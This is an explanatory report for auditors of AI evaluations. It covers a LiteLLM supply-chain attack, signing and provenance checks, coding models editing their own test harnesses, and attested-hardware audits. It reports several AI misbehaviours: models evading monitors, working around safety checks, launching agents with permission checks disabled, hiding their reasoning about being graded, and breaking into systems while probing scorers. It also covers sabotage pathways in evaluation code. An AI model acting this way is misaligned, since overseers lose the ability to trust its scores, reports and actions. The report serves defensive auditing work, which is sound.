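LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published the company's root cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), two days after the attack. They trace the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally included a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation,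 but they never revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that the platform's agents used. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted it to the few permissions the agents needed, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub usually requires a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not for changes made with this kind of token.

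With this access, the attacker ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement and push the change directly.

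The release would normally have needed approval from the office device, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier that week so that it could release bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, so the attacker started it with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to relax the rule anyway, and they think the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker also deleted the workflow logs through a third account, which made the investigation harder.

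On the day of the attack, LiteLLM said the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls" (*17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*, 2026). The later analysis doesn't support the word "independent". An owner of the GitHub organisation could change the release workflow, the protection on its repository and the approval rules, so one stolen token could defeat all three. This is a common-mode failure within one company's defences.

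Reports from the first days also give a different account of the theft. LiteLLM suspected at the time that the attacker had found the tokens in logs, where the coding tool Claude Code sometimes caused them to appear. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* and IT-Administrator reported this theory. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete and that the analysis of 23 October replaces them.

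General security audits had not prevented the attack either. LiteLLM's (2026) list of blog posts shows that it announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's controls worked over a period of time. By that date, the master key had gone unrevoked for more than three months.

### Exposure times and downloads

The times below come from TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), an Italian report based on LiteLLM's own account.

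| Where users could get version 1.107.0 | Time on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | About 2 hours 33 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | About 2 hours 4 minutes |

The security company Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine slightly earlier, at 13:20, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms identified the attack within six minutes of publication. LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California. The Docker images stayed up longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

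The Vanguard USA reports that Wiz put downloads of the malicious version from PyPI at about 49,000, based on data from the statistics service ClickPy. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, according to an estimate by the security firm Socket reported in Help Net Security. At that rate, PyPI would have served around 235,000 copies of all versions during the 103 minutes, so roughly a fifth of the downloads were of the malicious version. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installs in March took the newest release. The lower share may mean that more users have started pinning versions or waiting before they update. But this is only weak evidence of better habits, because the two figures come from different methods and traffic varies during the day.

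Automated downloads make the number of victims hard to estimate. After the March attack, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. The October estimate also leaves out the container images.

The malware stole passwords and keys, including keys for AI services. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, and checking which AI models they could reach. According to TecnoAndroid, the attacker added files to the package but did not change LiteLLM's own code, so there is no sign that the gateway changed questions or answers. However, the malware could also download and run further code, although Socket found none available to download when it checked on 21 October.

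### How signing works

A traditional signature uses a pair of keys, one that the publisher keeps private and one that it makes public. To sign a file, the publisher computes the file's hash and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the private key signed that hash. LiteLLM's container images had signatures of this kind in October, made with a stored key and cosign, a program from the open-source project Sigstore.

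The October attacker didn't need to copy the stored key, because the release system signed the image as usual. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October, along with other credentials. Users then had to decide whether the new key was genuine, knowing that the attacker had recently controlled the GitHub organisation that published it. LiteLLM later added the key's fingerprint to its incident post, and GitHub now shows the commit that introduced the key as verified.

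If a thief copies a signing key, auditors can't tell from the signature alone whether the owner signed a release before the theft or the thief signed it afterwards. They can still recognise older releases if they kept their hashes.

Sigstore offers another method, called keyless signing, which uses a new key for each signature:

1. The signer asks a service such as GitHub or Google to confirm its identity. The signer can be a person or a build job. For a build job on GitHub, the confirmation includes the repository, the workflow and the commit it ran from.
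2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the confirmation to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the confirmation and issues a certificate that links the key to the identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash and throws away the private key.
5. The program enters the signature and certificate in a public log.

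The certificate will usually have expired by the time a user checks the file, but the log entry shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. The user must also specify whose signature to accept, because anybody with a GitHub account can get a valid certificate for their own workflow. A check that accepts every valid certificate would accept an attacker's too.

The log is a transparency log, which means anyone can read it and nobody can secretly alter an old entry. Its software combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes this final hash, so outsiders who have kept earlier final hashes can tell if the operator rewrites the log. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million hashes to one.

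A malicious release can enter the public log as easily as an honest one, but a publisher can watch the log for signatures in its own name and investigate any it didn't expect. An entry is also hard to destroy because other people run and copy the log. The October attacker could not have deleted one, even though they could delete LiteLLM's workflow logs.

LiteLLM announced on 15 November that it had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. The change removes a key that someone could steal, but it wouldn't have prevented the October attack. The attacker ran LiteLLM's real release workflow, and Sigstore would have issued that workflow a valid certificate.

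### What a build record contains

A user needs a provenance record to know where a file's contents came from, because a signature doesn't show this. Many of these records use a format from in-toto, a project that began at New York University. An in-toto record lists the files it covers, each with its hash, and contains a claim about them, such as that they passed a test or that a certain system built them.

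For builds, the claim often follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that started at Google. A SLSA record identifies the build system and the instructions it received. It can also list the source code and other materials used in the build. SLSA's three build levels above zero depend on how hard the record is to forge.

| Level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
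|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the file | The record may have no signature, so it is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A malicious build step may be able to interfere with the record |
| 3 | A service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The service may have a flaw, or the build may use malicious source |

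A higher level gives a reader more reason to believe the record, but it doesn't make the source safer. A level 3 system could build a program from an attacker's repository and accurately record that it did. Someone still has to compare the record with what it should contain.

### Checking version 1.107.0

To make that comparison, an auditor has to write down the expected values before looking at the new release. These could come from the project's documentation or from the record of an earlier release the auditor has examined. LiteLLM's genuine source repository on GitHub is BerriAI/litellm. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the malicious container image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with an extra hyphen.

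| Condition | What the auditor should expect | Malicious container image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | LiteLLM's signing key | The release system had signed it | Pass |
| Expected builder | LiteLLM's release workflow | The same workflow, with the attacker's change | Pass, if the auditor checks only the workflow's name |
| Expected source repository | BerriAI/litellm | Berri-AI/litellm | Fail |
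| Expected commit | The commit behind the official 1.107.0 tag | A commit from the lookalike repository | Almost certainly fail |

The last result is an inference. A commit's identifier depends on every file in it, so a commit containing the malware would have a different identifier from the clean official one. The identifiers could match only if the lookalike repository held an exact copy of the official commit and the malware entered later, during the build.

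An auditor who stopped after the first two conditions would have accepted the image. Checking the third would have exposed it, but only with an exact comparison, because a person reading quickly might miss the hyphen that a program would detect. GitHub also gives every account and repository a permanent number. Where a record includes these numbers, an auditor should compare them too, because a lookalike repository will always have a different number, however similar its name.

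If the record identifies the exact version of the workflow, the auditor can make the second condition stricter by requiring a version that somebody has already reviewed. The malicious release would have failed this check because the attacker had edited the workflow. But releases would also fail after every legitimate edit, and because LiteLLM's release repository was private, an outsider could have seen that the workflow had changed but not how. A publisher who wants outsiders to make this check needs to show them the workflow.

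Help Net Security mentions the lookalike name only in connection with the container image, so the PyPI files need separate treatment. PyPI lets projects attach signed records to their files, and when a project uses Trusted Publishers, such a record can identify the repository and workflow that uploaded the file. It is unclear whether LiteLLM's PyPI files had a record, or what it contained. Because the upload came from LiteLLM's real release repository, a record of the upload alone would probably have looked normal, even though the workflow had fetched its code from somewhere else. An auditor would also have needed a record of the code's source.

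The certificate on a keyless signature identifies the repository where the release workflow ran. If a project keeps its code in a second repository and the workflow downloads it from there, the certificate doesn't show where the code came from, and the auditor has to look for that in the build record.

### What the signatures proved

The signature on the container image was valid evidence that LiteLLM's release system had signed that exact image. Checking it would have revealed any later change to the image, for example on a registry or in a company's internal copy. It could not show that anyone at LiteLLM wanted to publish the image, or that the image was free of malicious code.

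A rule that two engineers must approve a release is supposed to ensure that two people have looked at it, but GitHub could check only that two accounts had approved it, and one attacker was using both. The device in LiteLLM's office would have been a better safeguard because the attacker would have needed physical access to it, at least until the attacker used the owner's token to remove the rule. An auditor who reads that two people approved an evaluation tool should ask whether one administrator could have approved it alone or changed the rule.

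Reading the source code would not have revealed the malware either, because the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub didn't contain it. Menow's French report, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis*, points out that an audit of the repository alone could therefore have missed it. An independent rebuild from the official source would have produced different files from those in the PyPI package. Even comparing the file lists would have shown that the package contained startup files that the source did not.

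Menow also warns that the label "latest" in a configuration file doesn't show which image ran. If an evaluation used LiteLLM on the afternoon of 21 October and its records contain only that label, the auditor has to find the image's hash on the machine that ran it or treat the machine as compromised.

On 30 October, LiteLLM published a post about why the measures it took after March had failed. On 2 November, it announced a different release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. Such versions normally receive fixes but few new features, which would suit auditors who want to keep one release for months. On 23 November, LiteLLM reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped it strengthen the software and that more fixes were coming.

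One of the changes could make outside checking harder. LiteLLM now has a private registry, where it plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them (LiteLLM, *17 posts tagged with "security"*, 2026). This should give customers with access time to update before attackers can study the fix. But until LiteLLM publishes the source for a private release, an outsider can't rebuild it or compare it with public code. An auditor whose client uses such a release would have to ask LiteLLM for the source or wait until it is public, and until then could rely on little more than LiteLLM's signature.

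## Claude Opus 4.6: evaluation code debugged by the model it measures

In early 2026, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 work on the tools that Anthropic was using to test it. LiteLLM's attackers had to steal keys before they could change its software, but evaluators choose to let coding models edit their code.

### What Anthropic disclosed

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed that the company had used the model extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic noted the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

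Anthropic thought the risk was not significant, because it believed that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that the problem could grow, because teams with short schedules may accept code changes that they don't fully understand. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

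In the one-paragraph passage, Anthropic doesn't say which evaluations the model worked on, what it changed or who reviewed the changes. An auditor would need all of this to judge how much the work could have affected the scores.

Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Scores below certain limits would have easily ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached those limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. A fault in the evaluation code would therefore have affected this judgement less than one based on scores alone.

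### The criticism

In the newsletter review *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy. Wildeford called the disclosure "Wild!" and asked for independent evaluators with real authority. He credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail, which he thought most companies wouldn't do, but argued that openness can't replace oversight.

Anthropic's second reason is also partly circular. If Opus 4.6 had weakened the tests, they might have found nothing wrong with it. AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model, so some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. But Anthropic reported in the same system card that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Finding no evidence of bad intentions is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model that is worse at hiding things.

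A model can damage a scorer without having coherent goals of its own. It may make the scoring more lenient as a shortcut to a high score, or it may make a mistake. When METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, it found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

Anthropic was probably right that deliberate sabotage by Opus 4.6 was unlikely. But its two reasons for thinking so don't apply to ordinary errors, which are a more likely problem than sabotage when a team is in a hurry.

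### What later system cards add

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic said it already monitored pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and automatically monitored how its staff use Claude Code. Both safeguards could catch a suspicious edit to a scorer, but they are less likely to catch an innocent-looking error.

The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a new precaution. Before giving staff wide access to an early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. The card's account of the release decision says Anthropic found oversights late in the evaluation process, which could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's reasoning. The account doesn't repeat the Opus 4.6 disclosure.

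In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model often reasons about being graded and doesn't always show this in its written reasoning. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation of a code change may therefore miss some of what influenced the change.

Anthropic has since come to rely more on its models. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into production, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's August Risk Report. Evaluation code may not follow the same pattern, but reviewers across the company have more model-written code to read.

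Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", but none on evaluation code that the model wrote or repaired. A model's review may point out gaps that people missed, but it isn't independent evidence about the same model.

Other findings in the September card weaken the reasons Anthropic gave in February. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, it also found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. The model did this to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. An evaluator who asks such a model to get a broken test running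 has reason to check closely how it did so.

### A coding model compared with a compiler

Like the compiler in Thompson's attack, a coding model turns what a person wants into code that runs, and it can affect its successors. The differences between the two determine which checks an auditor can still use.

| | Compiler | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Machine code that few people read | Source code that people can read |
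| Same request twice | The same file, if the build is deterministic | Often different code |
| Rebuilding the tool | Possible bit for bit, with the source and build details | Not possible bit for bit in practice |
| Effect on successors | Compiles the next version | May write code, data or tests for the next model |

Auditors' main advantage is that they can read the code a model writes, though this helps only if someone does. Unlike Thompson's back door, a fault that a coding model adds to a scorer is in the source, where a careful reader can find it.

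Repeating a request to the model is a weak test. If a model put a harmful change into one in 100 scorers it wrote, an auditor who asked it for 20 new scorers would have about an 82% chance of getting 20 clean ones. The auditor should examine the code that the evaluation used rather than new samples from the same model.

Wheeler's double-compiling test doesn't work on the model itself, because it needs a tool that someone can rebuild from source. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that training usually gives different results even from identical inputs. A hash can confirm that two people have the same model file, but not that the developer trained the model as claimed. Cesarano and Monperrus also examined the supporting software and found that 48 open-source projects an AI system might typically use depended on 11,508 packages.

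A model's influence on its successors is harder to predict than a compiler's. Thompson's hidden code copied itself exactly, whereas a model would have to affect the next model through training, which might not preserve the intended effect. Anthropic still considered such influence in its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, whose eight main pathways include poisoned training data and back doors in code to help future misaligned models.

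Evaluation code offers a simpler route. If Anthropic keeps using a harness that Opus 4.6 repaired, any mistake in the repair will also affect the scores of later models. The scores would then understate or overstate how much those models differ from Opus 4.6.

### Packages that a coding assistant installs

A model that repairs a harness may also install software to make it work, and an auditor who reads only the scorer won't notice. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, September 2026) measured whether coding assistants look at the available evidence about a package's origin before installing it. Shan registered the design and the main statistical test in advance.

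The study used six real research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. Shan made nine versions of each:

- one was unchanged;
- four each had one valid trust signal: a signed release, a provenance record, a software bill of materials or a list of the project's official channels;
- two had a signature or provenance record from the wrong issuer;
- one had all four valid signals;
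- one had contradictory information about the project, copied from real cases.

In each trial, Shan gave an assistant one of these copies in an isolated container and asked it to install the software. In half of the main trials, the assistant had to request approval for each command, and a script approved every request. In the other half, its commands ran directly. Shan used the container's records, rather than the assistant's own account, to see which files the assistant opened and which commands it ran.

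The main study had 1,920 trials with three models. A smaller supplement tested three more capable models on only two of the nine versions, the unchanged one and the one with all four signals.

| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before any installation | Ran a verification command | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | No charge |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 | $0.01 |
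| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

In the main study, assistants opened a signal before installing in 9 trials (0.5%). They never ran a command to verify one, so they couldn't have told a forged signature from a real one. Approval requests didn't help, as only 3 of the 9 trials required approval.

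In Shan's registered test, assistants opened a signal in 8 of 1,344 trials with copies that had signals and in 0 of 384 trials with unchanged copies, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.50). This comparison is less useful than the overall rate because the unchanged copies had none of the added files to open.

Unusually, the containers had no network access, so most installation commands failed when they needed another package, and the assistants couldn't consult public signature logs. Shan also used one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistant, and an assistant explicitly told to check signatures might do better. All nine trials came from two of the six projects, so we can't tell from this study which signals work best. But six models from five developers almost never checked, so an evaluator shouldn't count on an assistant to check by itself.

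Shan used Claude, a model from one of the tested families, to help write the study's code and text. Shan reviewed all of Claude's output and released the logs, so other people can repeat the count without using that code.

Shan concludes that the program around the model should do the verification. For an evaluation harness, the installer can do this by accepting only files whose hashes are in the lockfile. The evaluator should also block the assistant from changing the lockfile or downloading from public registries. If the assistant needs a new package, a person can review it and add it to the stored copies. Without these controls, an assistant fixing an urgent problem on 24 March 2026 could have installed the malicious LiteLLM even if the evaluator carefully pinned packages elsewhere.

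### Checks on model-written evaluation code

Human review is the most direct check. The auditor should ask for the last version of the evaluation code that a person fully reviewed and compare it with the version that produced the scores. The auditor should start with the scorer, then check the code that sets time limits, prepares prompts and selects failed runs to exclude. These parts are usually much shorter than the whole harness.

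A harmful line of code can still look reasonable. In the invented example of 200 tasks, the scorer read only the first part of each answer. A model could have added that limit to stop very long answers from crashing the program, and truthfully said so in a comment. To catch the problem, a reviewer would need to know that some correct answers were long, so reading the code works best alongside reading some of the answers.

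To help find such errors, an auditor can ask a model from another developer to write a second scorer from the written marking rules, without showing it the first. The two scorers may still share honest mistakes, since models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public code. They are less likely to share sabotage, because the second model would have to make the same harmful change without seeing the first scorer.

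The auditor then runs both scorers on the same saved transcripts and compares the marks. This resembles the last step of Wheeler's test, because the marks should be identical if both scorers follow the rules, however different their code is. Agreement is weaker evidence here than it is there, because it covers only the saved answers and both scorers could be wrong.

In the invented example, the first scorer passes 30 answers and a correct second scorer passes 60. A person has to read only the 30 answers the scorers disagree on. If the second scorer also wrongly failed 10 of the long answers, the two would disagree on 20. Correcting those 20 would give 50 passes, or 25%, still above the 20% limit for extra safeguards. An imperfect second scorer can therefore be enough to reverse a wrong decision.

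Saved answers also let a developer correct its results later. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used an improved method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. The score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, and the best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

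Rescoring was not enough for BrowseComp with several agents working together. The new method found 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of them. Rescoring is also not enough for an auditor whenever a fault affects how the model produced its answers. For example, if a coding model had set too short a time limit, both scorers would correctly fail the unfinished work. The auditor should therefore also rerun some tasks on a harness that the tested model hasn't edited.

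### When the scorer is itself a model

When a model marks the answers, part of the scorer is no longer code that anyone can read. An auditor can pin a fixed-code scorer by its hash, but with a hosted model the auditor normally has only the model's name and can't see which file the company is running.

The company can change the model behind that name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. If a grading model changed that much, the models it graded could appear to improve or get worse even if they hadn't changed.

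A general model name can work like the movable tags in the Trivy attack. In the supplement to the coding-assistant study, Shan requested "gpt-5.6" and received GPT-5.6 Sol. Dated version names are better because the company normally promises not to change what they refer to, but the auditor has to trust that promise. If the company retires the version, nobody can repeat the marking. Shan acknowledges this and considers only the locally run model permanently repeatable.

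Using a grader from the developer under audit also creates a conflict of interest. The developer could make the grader lenient or strict, and because it runs the grader on its own servers, it might be able to recognise the audit's requests. Even an honest developer's model might favour answers that resemble its own. The Opus 4.6 card has a section on self-preference, and the September card has one on self-recognition bias. An auditor should at least change Inspect's default setting, in which the tested model grades its own answers.

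One solution is to grade with a model that has downloadable weights, which the auditor can run locally and pin by hash. The model may be a weaker grader than the best hosted models, and the hash doesn't help the auditor understand its decisions. The model's scores can also vary slightly between runs and machines. But another auditor can obtain exactly the same model years later, as long as someone has kept the file.

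If only a hosted model is good enough, the auditor can test it with answers that people have already marked. Suppose the grader passed all 50 correct answers in the set before the audit. If a later change makes it wrongly fail 10% of correct answers, grading the set again has about a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one error. If it wrongly fails only 2%, the chance drops to about 64%, so detecting small changes requires a larger set. The auditor should mix these answers with the real ones so that the company can't easily identify them and treat them differently. The auditor should also include wrong answers, to check whether the grader has started passing answers it should fail.

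For an important result, the auditor can use two graders from different companies, neither of them the developer under audit, and have people read the answers on which they disagree, along with a random sample of the rest. The log should include the date and each grader's exact name, settings, instructions and full replies. With these records, a person can still read a grader's reasons and mark the answers again, even if the model has disappeared and can't be rerun.

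## Running the audit inside attested hardware

An auditor can pin the harness and the grader, but the tested model usually stays on the developer's servers, where the auditor can't confirm which model is answering. Developers won't hand over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for the auditor to run on its own machine, because anyone with a copy could use or sell the model. If the auditor instead gives the tests to the developer, the developer might train the model on them. The public sees neither the weights nor the tests, so it has to take the score on trust.

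Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add that the audit may have to run on rented machines whose owner nobody fully trusts. They propose running the model and the tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the model's provider and the auditor can't see each other's files.

### How remote attestation works

A TEE is a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even an administrator shouldn't be able to read or change the program while it runs. The owner can still pause or stop it. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected single programs, which programmers often had to adapt. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine and can run ordinary software with few changes. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are similar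 but rely on some trusted parts outside the main processor.

Someone elsewhere needs evidence that a program is really running in a TEE. The hardware provides it through remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains as part of a design for checking an AI system that assesses grant applications. A typical exchange goes like this:

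1. The processor computes a hash of the code and settings that it loads into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
2. The person checking sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. The program can add a little data of its own, such as the hash of a test result.
4. The person checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the right one and that the measurement has the expected value.

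The last comparison depends on where the expected value comes from. If the program is open source and its build is reproducible, the auditor can build it and compute the measurement independently. If the program is secret, the developer has to supply the value. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the auditor then learns only that a program with this hash is running. The hash identifies the program but doesn't reveal whether it has a back door or marks answers correctly.

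### Attestable builds

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, use a TEE to connect a program to its source code. Their system works in six steps:

1. An open-source machine image starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
2. A control program in the image opens a sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions.
3. The sandbox reports the hash of the commit it downloaded. The control program stores this hash and won't accept another.
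4. The build runs in the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished file.
6. The hardware signs a statement that links the image, the commit and the finished file. The statement goes into a public transparency log, and the system destroys the TEE.

The sandbox is necessary because the measurement covers only what the TEE contained when it started. Build scripts can run any code, and without a sandbox a malicious script could replace the stored commit hash with the hash of a clean version.

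Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves. It added 42 seconds to the start of a build and about 14% to the build time, or up to 68% with a stricter sandbox. It could build large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to their code or build scripts.

Nobody has to repeat an attestable build, so unlike an independent rebuild, it doesn't depend on honest builds giving identical files. It also works for closed-source software. However, users have to trust the maker of the hardware, whereas a rebuild lets them choose among several people and machines to trust.

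Hugenroth and colleagues believe their method would have prevented or limited the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers added code on a company's build server without changing its source repository. It would have done less against the LiteLLM attack of October 2026, because a TEE would have run the attacker's changed build instructions and signed an accurate record of them.

Users also need an image they can trust for the first step. *Kettle* (2026) describes a later system whose own releases are reproducible, so an outsider can compute the expected measurement without relying on the service's operators.

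### Attestable audits of AI models

Schnabl and colleagues apply the same idea to a model and its tests. Their design has three stages.

Some TEEs don't have enough memory for a large model. Before the audit, the developer can have a TEE compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of the original and compressed models.

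A new trusted execution environment (TEE) creates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it. The developer encrypts the model with this key, the auditor encrypts the test code and data with it, and both send their encrypted files to the TEE. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the statement goes into a public log.

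When the developer later offers the model to the public, it loads the model into another TEE. The TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the audit statement and stops if they differ. Each user can get a signed statement that links the reply they receive to the audited model and its score.

The last stage addresses the simplest fraud open to a developer, letting the auditor test one model while selling another. It works only if the developer also runs its public service inside TEEs, which is a much bigger commitment than a single audit.

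The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. It used three tests with 500 prompts each: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (a test for toxic replies).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
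| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, graphics processor, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE cost about 2.2 times as much per token as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but according to their table, that is the ratio for the four cores without a TEE. The TEE ran at 1.84 tokens per second, so a million-token evaluation would take more than six days and cost $58. The graphics processor would finish in under an hour and a half for $1.20.

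Most of the slowdown comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 such a TEE couldn't cover several graphics processors at once, so the largest models would not have fit.

Compression matters more for safety than the cost does. With 500 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.2 percentage points, so the three results for the 4-bit model could differ by chance. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the model in the TEE, but the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a gap this large could put the compressed model below the limit when the full model is above it. The signed statement from the preparation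 stage shows that one model came from the other, but not that they are equally capable. An auditor should therefore insist on testing the full model when a low score would count as evidence of safety.

Releasing only one overall result protects the developer's secrets, but it prevents the auditor from reading some of the answers, which is the best defence against a faulty scorer. In the invented example of 200 tasks, the TEE would run the faulty scorer exactly as written and sign a score of 15%. The auditor should agree with the developer beforehand that the TEE will also return a random sample of full answers, encrypted so that only the auditor can read them.

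### Imamura's two certificates

In the design above, the auditor knows the test code because the auditor supplied it. Imamura deals with software that the developer keeps secret from outsiders. A TEE can still inspect this software and sign the findings. Imamura's design uses one TEE program to build the software and another to audit it.

Let S be the secret source code and C the secret build settings. H(S) is the hash of S, and m(B) is the measurement of the finished program B. The expression AR(d) stands for an attestation report, signed by the hardware, that includes the data d. The two certificates are then:

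- **Build certificate:** AR_builder( H( H(S), H(C), m(B) ) )
- **Audit certificate:** AR_auditor( H( H(S), H(C), H(X), K, V ) )

In the second formula, K is the audit's settings and V is its verdict, both public. X is any private supporting material, such as a mathematical proof that the program is correct. Along with the certificate, the developer sends the list of values inside each outer hash so that the verifier can read them. The outer hash is used only to make the list short enough to fit in the report.

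The build certificate shows that this source code produced a program with this measurement. The audit certificate shows that the same source code received this verdict. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer builds the program in the first TEE, audits its source code in the second, and receives the two certificates.
2. The developer installs the finished program on the machine where it will run.
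3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The machine attests to the measurement of the program it is running.
5. The verifier computes the builder's measurement from its public release and checks that the build certificate is genuine.
6. The verifier does the same for the auditor program and the audit certificate.
7. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same H(S) and H(C), and that m(B) in the build certificate equals the measurement from step 4.

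Step 7 prevents a developer from auditing clean code and then running something else. If every check passes, the verifier knows that the running program came from source code that received the stated verdict, without seeing the source or the program.

Imamura also sketches how to link a benchmark score to undisclosed weights. Here S is the weights file, so the design needs no build certificate. An auditor program runs the benchmark in a TEE that includes a graphics processor, and the verdict is the model's score, such as how well it resists hidden instructions in the text it reads. Later, an open-source server loads the weights in another TEE, computes their hash and includes it in the attestation. Anyone can check the server's code, so they can trust the hash it reports and compare it with the one in the audit certificate. If the hashes match, the server is running the model that got the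 score.

Imamura hasn't built this version. The prototype checked a Python script's syntax and scanned it with Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python code. It then produced a signed report linking the findings to the script's hash. It didn't test a model, and it covered only the creation of the audit certificate, not the verifier's checks. The prototype shows that existing audit tools can run in a TEE, but it provides no evidence about the cost or reliability of testing a large model this way.

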